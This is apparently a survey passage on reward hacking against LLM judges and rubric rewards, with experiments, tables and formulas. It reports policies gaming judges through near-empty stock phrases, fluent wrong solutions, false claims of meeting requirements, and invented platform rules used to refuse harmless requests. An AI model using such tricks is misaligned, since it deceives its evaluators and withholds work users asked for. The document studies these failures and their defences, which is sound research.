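They draw a similar distinction for scalar scores. Suppose the reward is true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Selecting for high reward then also selects for lucky noise, and the share of any gain in reward that reflects real quality is

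$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, 80% of the gain in reward reflects a real gain in quality. Quality rises more slowly than the reward but never falls, so this kind of noise can't produce the decline in quality that Gao and colleagues observed. They attribute the decline mainly to answers moving outside the range that the reward model learned from.

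### Experiments with planted errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested the two kinds of error by adding them to an otherwise perfect checker and training policies to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Randomly flipping rewards mostly delayed learning and had little effect on the final score. Making the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word produced very different results.

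When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open its answers with it and otherwise reasoned much as before. Every answer then earned the reward, so the policy had nothing more to learn from and its score stalled below the normal level. When the word was "python", the policy began writing code and inventing the output. According to figures collected in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, the final scores were 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker.

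The outcome depended largely on how often the policy already produced a trigger and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Triggers associated with worse answers caused collapse if they were common, but tended to die out if they were rare. This suggests that some of a judge's systematic errors will never matter, though it is hard to know in advance which ones.

The survey also supports the estimate that random errors weaken the signal. For a checker that accepts a share $\rho^{+}$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^{-}$ of right ones at random, the average signal shrinks by the factor

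$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

With both rates at 20%, $J$ is 0.6, the same as for Judge 2. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions only lowered a policy's maths score from 75.9% to 72.0%. Random errors can be more harmful than this. A different policy collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, and in another study, flipping the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3 to 4.7 points.

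These experiments used tasks with known answers and rewards of 0 or 1, so their numbers don't carry over directly to judges of stories or advice. But they confirm that a judge can start with fewer errors and still train a worse policy. In one test, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept any answer within a certain distance of the correct one, and the policy levelled off at a mediocre score. They then had the checker accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer. This removed some of the checker's errors and added none, but the policy ended up worse, apparently because the remaining errors all pushed its answers in the same direction.

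## How policies learn to exploit a judge

Egashira and colleagues planted the errors in their checker, so they knew exactly what those errors were. The judges that developers use also have errors, but nobody knows all of them. A policy can learn to exploit these errors without planning to, because training reinforces whichever of its answers get more reward than they deserve.

### Rewards for near-empty answers

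*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an obvious failure in training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on 30,000 questions. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge compared each response with a reference answer and replied yes or no. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens during training. When the trained policy was given 5,000 new questions, it responded to 94% of them with only a single stock phrase announcing that reasoning was about to begin. The judge marked about 90% of the policy's responses correct.

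Comparing a response with a known answer is about the easiest task for a judge, so the researchers checked whether other models made the same mistake. They used ten responses that contain no answer: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and six phrases that introduce a solution, three of them not in English. The table shows how often each judge accepted these responses as correct, averaged over five sets of maths and general questions, and the highest rate for any one response on any one set.

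| Judge | Average acceptance (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| The same, with added negative examples | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Within the Qwen2.5 family, judges with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted few of the empty responses and judged ordinary answers well, while those with 32 and 72 billion accepted far more of the empty responses. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large model tends to solve the question itself and then compare the reference answer with its own solution, ignoring the response. In support of this, removing the question from the judge's prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter judge's acceptance rate on school maths problems from 87.6% to zero. The rate fell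 from 51.4% to 4.9% on one set of general questions, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on the other. However, a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

Asking the judge to reason first was an unreliable defence. With reasoning and a majority vote over five judgements, the large judge's average acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the 7-billion-parameter judge's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

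Extra training data was the remedy that worked. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 judged responses, had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. Such a sentence typically restates the task without solving it, so they labelled all 20,000 as wrong and fine-tuned a judge on the original and new data together. None of the ten test responses appeared among the new examples, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of forbidden phrases. Its agreement with human graders stayed about the same, at 0.90 compared with 0.91 without the added examples (on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

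The added examples account for less of the 7-billion-parameter judge's improvement than its first and last figures suggest. Most of the improvement, from 12.6% to 1.1%, came with fine-tuning on the original 160,000 examples, although the fine-tuned judges also used a different prompt. The added examples helped mainly on one set of general questions, where they cut average acceptance from 5.2% to 0.7%. They also address only one kind of flaw, answers without content, so a judge that has learned to reject those may still accept a full page of wrong reasoning.

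### Which flaw a policy finds first

As with the planted errors, some of a judge's flaws may never matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict before training which ones would. Suppose a policy writes $N$ responses per training step, a share $p$ of them follow some empty pattern, and the judge accepts that pattern with probability $a$. The number of rewards that the pattern collects per step, which they call its exposure, is

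$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,a$$

If a policy generates 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A pattern that appears in 1% of them and that the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. The first should dominate the policy's responses sooner, although the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

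To test this, the researchers first fine-tuned their 1.5-billion-parameter policy on data containing 14 patterns of empty response, in varying amounts, because it almost never wrote empty responses to maths problems (19 of 174,760 samples). They then trained it against seven judges. The policy came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure took over first. The pattern that the judge accepted most often took over first in only six.

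The more accurate of two closely related judges was the riskier one. A verifier with a static accuracy of 97.9% accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems, and policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from was 93.3% accurate but accepted the same patterns less often, and policies exploited it in one of three runs. The accuracy figures don't reflect these flaws because ordinary test answers don't contain the patterns.

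Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, and GRPO's normalisation probably explains why. If a judge accepts a share $q$ of the responses in a group of eight, each accepted response has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The factor of 7/8 comes from using the sample standard deviation. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses on hard problems, which gives an accepted response an advantage of nearly 2. On easy problems they accepted almost two-thirds, for an advantage of about 0.7. When the judge accepts an empty response on a hard problem, that response is often the only one in its group to receive any reward, so training reinforces it strongly.

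Exposure predicts which pattern the policy exploits first, but not which it exploits later. In several runs, a second pattern that the judge accepted more often later displaced the first. The experiments also needed the artificial head start, since the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps without it. Zhao and colleagues saw their policy collapse without a head start, perhaps because ordinary solutions often begin with a stock phrase and the policy only had to stop there.

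Newer judges are harder to fool in this way. Lyu and colleagues audited Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, and found that it accepted no pattern on more than 1.5% of problems. Another 2026 model, Qwen3.6-35B, rejected nearly all the patterns but accepted a lone punctuation mark on 85% of problems.

### Wrong answers that look right

Some responses that exploit a judge are harder to spot. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), the judge saw a school maths problem and a proposed solution, but no reference answer. The table shows the results of training a policy of half a billion parameters against three judges from the same family. Before training, the policy answered 33% of held-out problems correctly.

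| Judge size | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Correct answers at step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 9% |
| 3B | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% |

The weakest judge eventually accepted almost everything, while the policy lost most of its ability to do arithmetic. The strongest judge caused no visible harm but no improvement either. The same policy also did not measurably improve when Wang rewarded it directly for correct answers, so the judge was not the reason for the lack of progress. The comparison is clearer for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, which gained about five points from the correct-answer reward and nothing detectable from any of the judges.

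Most of the wrong answers the judge accepted were fluent solutions that contained a mistake. In one, only the final addition was wrong. A judge without a reference answer can check whether a solution reads like a good one more easily than whether its result is correct, so training against it rewards solutions that read like good ones even when their results are wrong.

The extent to which a policy fooled a judge depended mainly on how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start. Judges that were better at this were fooled less, with a correlation of −0.69 across 12 combinations of policy and judge. Judge size predicted the outcome only roughly. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of initially rejected wrong answers that they came to accept levelled off at between 37% and 85%, depending on the model family.

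On maths problems, researchers can detect that a policy is exploiting the judge by checking its answers against the correct ones. On open-ended requests, they need a gold evaluator to detect this, and the policy may learn to exploit that evaluator too.

### Reasoning judges and a rising gold score

Liu and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind. Their gold evaluator was GPT-OSS-120B, which reasons at length before scoring an answer from 0 to 9. It scored about 164,000 answers that models other than the policies had written to a broad mixture of user requests. The researchers used these scores to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The direct-verdict judges learned only the scores, while the reasoning judges first learned to imitate both the gold evaluator's written reasoning and its scores, then went through reinforcement learning.

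The judges supplied the reward for three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, over up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. During training, the gold evaluator scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out requests. Early trials had produced answers designed to manipulate the judge, so the judging instructions included a warning to treat any such answer as very poor.

All the policies trained with direct-verdict judges ended in severe reward hacking. Most eventually received close to the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores rose and then fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

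With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge still got worse in the end, though less so than those trained with a direct-verdict judge of the same size. Greater static accuracy doesn't explain the sustained rise, because the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9 out of 100 for agreement with the gold evaluator, below the 14-billion-parameter direct-verdict judge's 87.8.

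### What the best-scoring policy wrote

By reading the answers, the researchers found that the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had largely stopped doing what users asked. The gold scores alone could have led them to conclude that reasoning judges solve the problem. In one example, the user wanted at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The policy refused, claiming that the platform's rules prohibited such writing. It then added a false sign that the answer had ended, a note praising the refusal, and a set of invented rules that prohibited exactly this request.

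The gold evaluator gave this answer 9 out of 9. In its written reasoning, it treated the invented rules as real, judged the refusal correct on that basis, and found nothing manipulative. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy throughout the 100 answers they examined. They rewrote the judging instructions several times, eventually describing this specific trick, but the trick still worked on GPT-OSS-120B.

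One probable reason is that the judge cannot independently check which rules apply. Some requests do call for a refusal, and the judge's only information about the situation is its prompt, which includes the policy's answer. The judge can therefore mistake text at the end of that answer for background information. This explanation also fits the sudden rise in the gold score, since a policy might need hundreds of steps to find a combination of several tricks by chance but could quickly come to use it widely once it earned high rewards.

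The trick worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6%, above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). That score alone would place an 8-billion-parameter model that refuses harmless requests among the best creative writers available. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, the Llama policy scored 39.1%. The two Qwen policies did not match its results.

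When Liu and colleagues trained the same Llama model with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared answers two at a time, the policy learned a different trick and scored even higher. It added requirements of its own to the user's request and then satisfied them. GPT-4.1 often marked down the competing answer for not meeting these added requirements. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%.

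### What the reasoning judges needed

Liu and colleagues varied the judge to find out where the high gold scores came from. First, they trained reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, without having them imitate the gold evaluator's reasoning. Then they gave a direct-verdict judge a rubric that the gold evaluator had written for each request. Finally, they had judges imitate shorter reasoning from the gold evaluator, run at lower effort settings.

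| Judge | Agreement with gold evaluator | Policies according to gold evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct verdict | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, direct verdict with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, imitating low-effort reasoning | 79.9 | More severe hacking than at medium effort |
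| 8B, imitating medium-effort reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below high effort on average |
| 4B, imitating high-effort reasoning | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, imitating high-effort reasoning | 89.3 | High scores |

Agreement was a poor predictor of the outcome. The judge with the highest agreement in the table used rubrics, but policies trained with it still ended in reward hacking. At 4 billion parameters, imitating the gold evaluator's reasoning raised agreement by less than a point but completely changed the result. At 8 billion, two judges both had an agreement of 86.0, but policies trained with the one that imitated medium-effort reasoning were better than those trained with the one that imitated none.

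Writing out reasoning was therefore not enough on its own. An untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also reasoned before scoring, and the policies trained with it improved only a little. The comparison of effort levels is slightly less well controlled than the others, because the low-effort judge was trained on 125,000 examples and the other two on about 165,000.

In the table, "reward hacking" means that the training judge's scores and the gold scores diverged. In the last two rows, both scores rose together, but this does not necessarily mean that the policies improved. The one policy described in detail raised both scores by fooling both judges.

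### Did the judges inherit their teacher's blind spots?

A judge trained to imitate the gold evaluator's reasoning may also acquire its weaknesses, in which case a policy that learns to fool the judge would also fool the gold evaluator. This explanation is an inference from the results. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold evaluator's reasoning was essential, but they did not test whether particular weaknesses passed from the gold evaluator to the judge.

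The ablations fit the explanation well. All the judges were trained with the gold evaluator's scores, but only those that also learned to imitate its long reasoning produced policies that it rated highly. In the work on near-empty answers, the 72-billion-parameter model that accepted two-thirds of them had also labelled the 160,000 examples in Zhao and colleagues' training set, yet the small judge fine-tuned on those labels accepted only 1.1%. So a student trained on its teacher's verdicts on ordinary answers does not necessarily inherit the teacher's weaknesses. These results do not show whether it would inherit them from the teacher's reasoning.

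There are at least two other explanations. One is that many language models share the same weaknesses without inheriting them from one another. GPT-4.1 was fooled by the refusals even though it hadn't trained any of the judges, but it comes from the same company as GPT-OSS-120B and may resemble it. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) provides evidence from more varied models. Zhou trained Qwen3 policies on school maths against a judge with no reference answers. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%, and the wrong answers also fooled Llama and Gemma judges. Even when Zhou required judges from three families to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

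The other explanation is that imitating the teacher made the judges harder to fool. If a judge has crude flaws, the policy can learn a crude trick that a stronger evaluator catches, so the gold score falls. If a better judge blocks the crude tricks, only sophisticated ones still raise the reward, and those are more likely to work on strong models in general, including the gold evaluator. On this view, the high gold scores show the limits of the gold evaluator.

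These explanations lead to different predictions. If blind spots are inherited, policies trained against a judge that imitated another strong model should fool that model more than they fool GPT-OSS-120B. If the weaknesses are common to most models, the choice of teacher should matter little. A simpler test would be to show the policy's refusals to the judges trained by reinforcement learning alone. If those judges rejected the refusals, that would suggest the weakness came from imitation. If they accepted them too, the weakness probably existed without imitation, and the policies trained against those judges had found an easier exploit first.

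### Why Raychev and colleagues found the opposite ranking

In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, training with direct-verdict judges produced the better policy in seven of eight settings. The two studies differ in nearly every part of their design.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General user requests | Short stories |
| Gold evaluator | GPT-OSS-120B, reasons before scoring | Qwen3-32B trained on Reddit votes, direct verdict |
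| Training of reasoning judges | Imitation of gold evaluator's reasoning, then GRPO | GRPO only |
| Training of direct-verdict judges | Supervised, on gold scores | Supervised, on gold verdicts |
| Reward | Mainly a score from 0 to 9 | Winner of a pair |
| Policy training | GRPO | Online DPO |
| Length | Up to 1,200 steps | About 460 steps |
| Better judge according to gold evaluator | Reasoning | Direct verdict |

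Of the differences between the two studies, the training of the reasoning judges has the best evidence behind it. Raychev and colleagues used GRPO alone, and their gold evaluator wrote no reasoning that a smaller judge could have imitated. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges in roughly the same way, the advantage over direct verdicts largely disappeared. Reasoning judges trained by GRPO alone therefore had no clear advantage over direct-verdict judges in either study. The lack of imitation could explain a tie in the story experiments, but not why the reasoning judges did worse.

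The gold evaluator could account for the rest. In both studies, the winning type of judge was the one that most resembled the gold evaluator. That resemblance was already a concern in the story experiments. In Liu and colleagues' study it favours the reasoning judges, because the gold evaluator, GPT-OSS-120B, reasons and those judges had learned to reason as it does. If shared errors inflated the gold scores in both studies, that would explain both rankings, and neither would be strong evidence about which kind of judge trains policies to write better. This is also an inference, but it is consistent with the follow-up check, in which a different Qwen3 judge only slightly preferred the direct-verdict policies' stories.

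Training length probably plays a smaller part. Liu and colleagues' gold scores rose sharply after step 700, but the story runs had ended by then, so a late change could have been missed. However, a step covers a different amount of data in each study, and several policies trained with reasoning judges on stories were already declining. More training might have reversed the decline, though nothing in the results suggests it would.

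The format of the reward is an unlikely cause, since Liu and colleagues found the same ranking with pairwise judges as with scores. The algorithm is harder to rule out because neither study trained policies with both online DPO and GRPO. Online DPO learns from one pair per prompt, discards most pairs on which the judge's verdicts conflict, and keeps the policy closer to its starting point than GRPO without a KL penalty does. Any of these could make the policy slower to discover an elaborate trick.

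The task may limit which tricks a policy can use. A gold evaluator trained on pairs of stories would probably treat a refusal as a failed story, however good the excuse. But GPT-4.1 accepted such refusals on creative-writing prompts, so asking for fiction doesn't by itself prevent the trick. Protection more likely depends on what the evaluator learned in training.

A fairly small experiment could separate the two leading explanations. Using one task and one training algorithm, it would compare direct-verdict judges, reasoning judges trained by GRPO alone, and reasoning judges that imitate either of two different teachers. Both teachers and human readers would then score every policy. If each teacher preferred the policies trained with judges that imitate it, and the readers did not share those preferences, resemblance to the gold evaluator would be the better explanation. The human readers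 matter most, because both published rankings rely entirely on language models. The best-scoring policy did not write the essay about habits that the prompt requested, and a human reader would have noticed this immediately.

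## Rubrics as rewards and their gaps

Rubrics did not prevent reward hacking in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but developers like rubrics partly because they are easier to inspect than an overall score. If an answer gets a surprisingly high reward, a developer can look up which criteria the judge credited. The judge can still misapply a criterion, and the rubric can omit something that matters.

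### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each training prompt has its own list of criteria, which language models usually write before training begins. The medical prompts in RubricHub, a public dataset used in most of the studies below, have about 30 criteria each on average. Criteria with positive weights describe what a good answer contains, and those with negative weights describe faults. The judge reads the answer and marks whether each criterion holds, often all in one call. Let $g_k$ be 1 if criterion $k$ holds and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_k$ be its weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

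$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

This is the weighted share of criteria that the answer satisfies, where avoiding a fault counts as satisfying its criterion.

Suppose a user asks how to treat a small burn. The rubric has three criteria: cool the burn under running water (weight 5), cover it loosely (weight 3) and name the signs that call for a doctor (weight 2). One answer meets only the first two criteria and earns 8/10, or 0.8. Another meets all three but also wrongly recommends spreading butter on the burn. No criterion mentions butter, so this answer earns 1.0. If a GRPO group contained only these two answers, training would reinforce the one that recommends butter, even though the judge marked every criterion correctly.

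### Weak and strong judges

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI studied the two problems separately. In each of two subjects, medicine and science, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the policies' answers with the same rubrics. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

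Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just gained credit. They calculated what share of this new credit, by weight, all three panel judges rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% at first, 65% at the end | 63% at first, 75% at the end |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, followed a similar pattern. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, the policy reached 31.9% and stayed close to it. Using a larger policy did not help, as the rejected share also rose by about 25 points at 14 and 32 billion parameters.

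The researchers also measured how well the judges matched medical and science experts, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong judge about 80 and the weak judge about 75. Since the strong judge matched the experts as well as the panel did, some of the credit that the panel rejected may reflect reasonable disagreement. The weak judge was four to six points behind, a small gap in static accuracy for such a large difference in training.

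A language model sorted the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements, such as giving two of three required examples. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer left unstated or unsupported. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic or named a related idea but didn't make the specific claim. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements might prevent some errors of the first kind, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

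### The self-internalization gap

Having three frontier models check every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each prompt. The same policy then computes the average log-probability per token of each answer $o$ twice, with the rubric in view ($\ell_{\text{rubric}}$) and without it ($\ell_{\text{prompt}}$). The self-internalization gap is the average difference:

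$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\big[\ell_{\text{prompt}}(o) - \ell_{\text{rubric}}(o)\big]$$

If an answer averages −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap of zero means the policy is as likely to write such answers without the rubric as with it. The gap should therefore move towards zero if the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted, but not if it learns to exploit the judge's scoring errors.

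This works only if the policy writes good answers when it can see the rubric. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored those answers at 75% before training and 75–83% throughout. Without the rubric, the policy started at 25% and never exceeded about 38%. Showing the untrained model the rubric raised its score far more than reinforcement learning did.

In all four runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. The weak judge's own reward peaked at or near the end of training, so it did not indicate when to stop. In tests with three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's reward on a 100-point scale. Stopping at the training reward's peak would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 points, so the gap was a better guide to when to stop, though even the worse choice lost little reward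 in these runs.

The gap also can't reveal what a rubric omits, because the target answers were written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, but the final policy was worse than the starting model in several respects.

### What stronger judging could not fix

The panel compared the final policy from that run with the starting model, first with the rubrics and then without them. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The panel's ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

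| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

With the strong judge, overall quality still declined, but less than half as much as with the weak judge in medicine and about a fifth as much in science. Even a perfect judge can only apply the criteria it has. In these medical rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for including desired content and 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, satisfaction of the inclusion criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of the avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers (25.6% to 60.4%), which are easy to append to any answer. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

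The comparison without rubrics was also biased, because the panel was instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a short, accurate answer above a longer list with several mistakes. A reader who wanted thoroughness might prefer the trained policy more often. The decline was also much smaller on HealthBench's questions, where the overall rating fell by 0.24. Still, the loss of factual correctness is hard to attribute to taste. Mahmoud and colleagues did not vary the rubrics, so they could show only that the decline is consistent with the imbalance in the criteria.

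### Judges that check the evidence

One remedy for misapplied criteria is to let the judge use tools. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained a 4-billion-parameter judge that can run short Python programs. In one test case, an answer had to contain the letter "p" at least 15 times, and one candidate had 16 while the other had 13. The judge counted the letters with a program and chose correctly in all six runs. An existing 8-billion-parameter judge, which could only read the answers, chose the wrong one every time.

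Liu and Wang then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with each judge and tested it on IFEval, a set of instructions that software can check. Before training, the policy followed every instruction on 72.1% of prompts. This rose to 76.0% with the tool-using judge and fell to 63.4% with the reading-only one. The policy trained with the reading-only judge had learned to end answers by explicitly claiming to meet the requirements. It did so in 56 of 541 answers, compared with one before training, but such claims don't affect software checks such as word counts.

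The lack of tools doesn't fully explain this failure. Another 8-billion-parameter judge without tools produced a policy that scored 75.0%, with only one such claim. The judges also differed in how they wrote their rubrics and whether they compared answers in pairs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tools on the policy.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports the same behavior in tasks where counting doesn't help. The policy increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. After 600 steps, all eight answers received full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric reward could not distinguish between them. The researchers regraded suspicious answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each criterion. Requiring quotes makes empty claims easier to catch, but the judge still has to decide whether the quoted text meets the criterion.

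Another approach is to have a language model extract a value from the answer and let software check it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. The extracting model never sees the correct value, so it can't copy that value by mistake. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, policies trained with the full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than policies trained only on checks of the final answer. The method has several other parts, so the extraction step may account for only some of the gain.

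Agents that carry out long tasks are harder to judge because much of the evidence lies outside the final answer. An agent might say it updated a budget when the saved total is wrong. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge that searches the agent's record of actions and the files it leaves behind. In one example, the judge found $1,147 in a saved report but $1,832.48 in the account data the agent had retrieved. A separate step checks every finding against its source before the judge can use it in a verdict.

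On 2,586 human-labelled criteria, this judge scored 0.96 out of 1 at spotting unmet ones. The best existing system scored 0.92, and a judge that read only the agent's reply scored 0.65. It also caught 97% of planted failures, with false alarms on 2% of clean runs. But Sanayei and colleagues tested it only on finished episodes, so nobody knows how well it would work against a policy that adapts to it. It would also be expensive to use in training. Judging 100 episodes with GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $298, so a modest training run of 300 steps with 512 episodes each would cost more than $450,000 in judging alone.

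### Rubric Dropout

A policy can learn a shortcut more easily if the same criteria count at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore leave out a random share $f$ of the criteria each time. With $m_k$ equal to 1 for the criteria that remain and 0 for the rest, the reward (for positive weights) becomes

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

All the answers in a group are scored on the same criteria, since otherwise an answer could win just by getting an easier list.

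Before GRPO's normalisation, dropout leaves the average advantage unchanged apart from its scale and adds noise with variance

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $\delta_k$ is how far the answer's mark on criterion $k$ lies above or below the group average. Suppose two answers each lead their group by four points, one through a single criterion of weight 4 and the other through four criteria of weight 1. Taking $\delta_k$ as 1 for simplicity, the noise has four times the variance for the first answer ($4^2 = 16$ compared with $4 \times 1^2 = 4$). A trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than broad improvement does. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

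They trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold evaluator, on questions and rubrics that were not part of training. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers rose to 72%. The table shows average gold scores over steps 400 to 600:

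| Policy and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never lowered the average score at these two rates, but at 60% the 8-billion-parameter policy's medical score fell to 27.7, slightly below its score without dropout. The gains in medicine are small enough to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues repeated one configuration, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout, and the second run scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, which would erase the gain.

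Rubrics often state one requirement several times in different words. If three criteria are near-copies and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout removes such criteria together. In the reported comparisons, it raised gold scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the largest gain comes from comparing it with that weaker repeat run, and it scored lower than the first run.

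Dropout slows the decline without stopping it. With 50% dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy still lost 16.4 points in science after its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak of 67.5% would have been better than finishing either run, if the developers had known when to stop. Dropout also can't discourage an error that no criterion covers, such as recommending butter for the burn. The gold evaluator scored answers against rubrics too, so the experiment provides little evidence about faults that rubrics tend to miss.

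### Protocol-level rubrics

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the weighted sum itself, which lets a policy make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. Given the message "My baby has a fever", a policy trained on this sum wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case. One criterion was that the answer should not bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

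The researchers showed this incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Their remedy, protocol-level rubrics, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. In medical triage these are ruling out emergencies, working up the case and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose a group has two easy criteria, which the policy meets 90% of the time, and a hard one, which it meets 20% of the time. If these chances are independent, the answer earns the group's weight with probability

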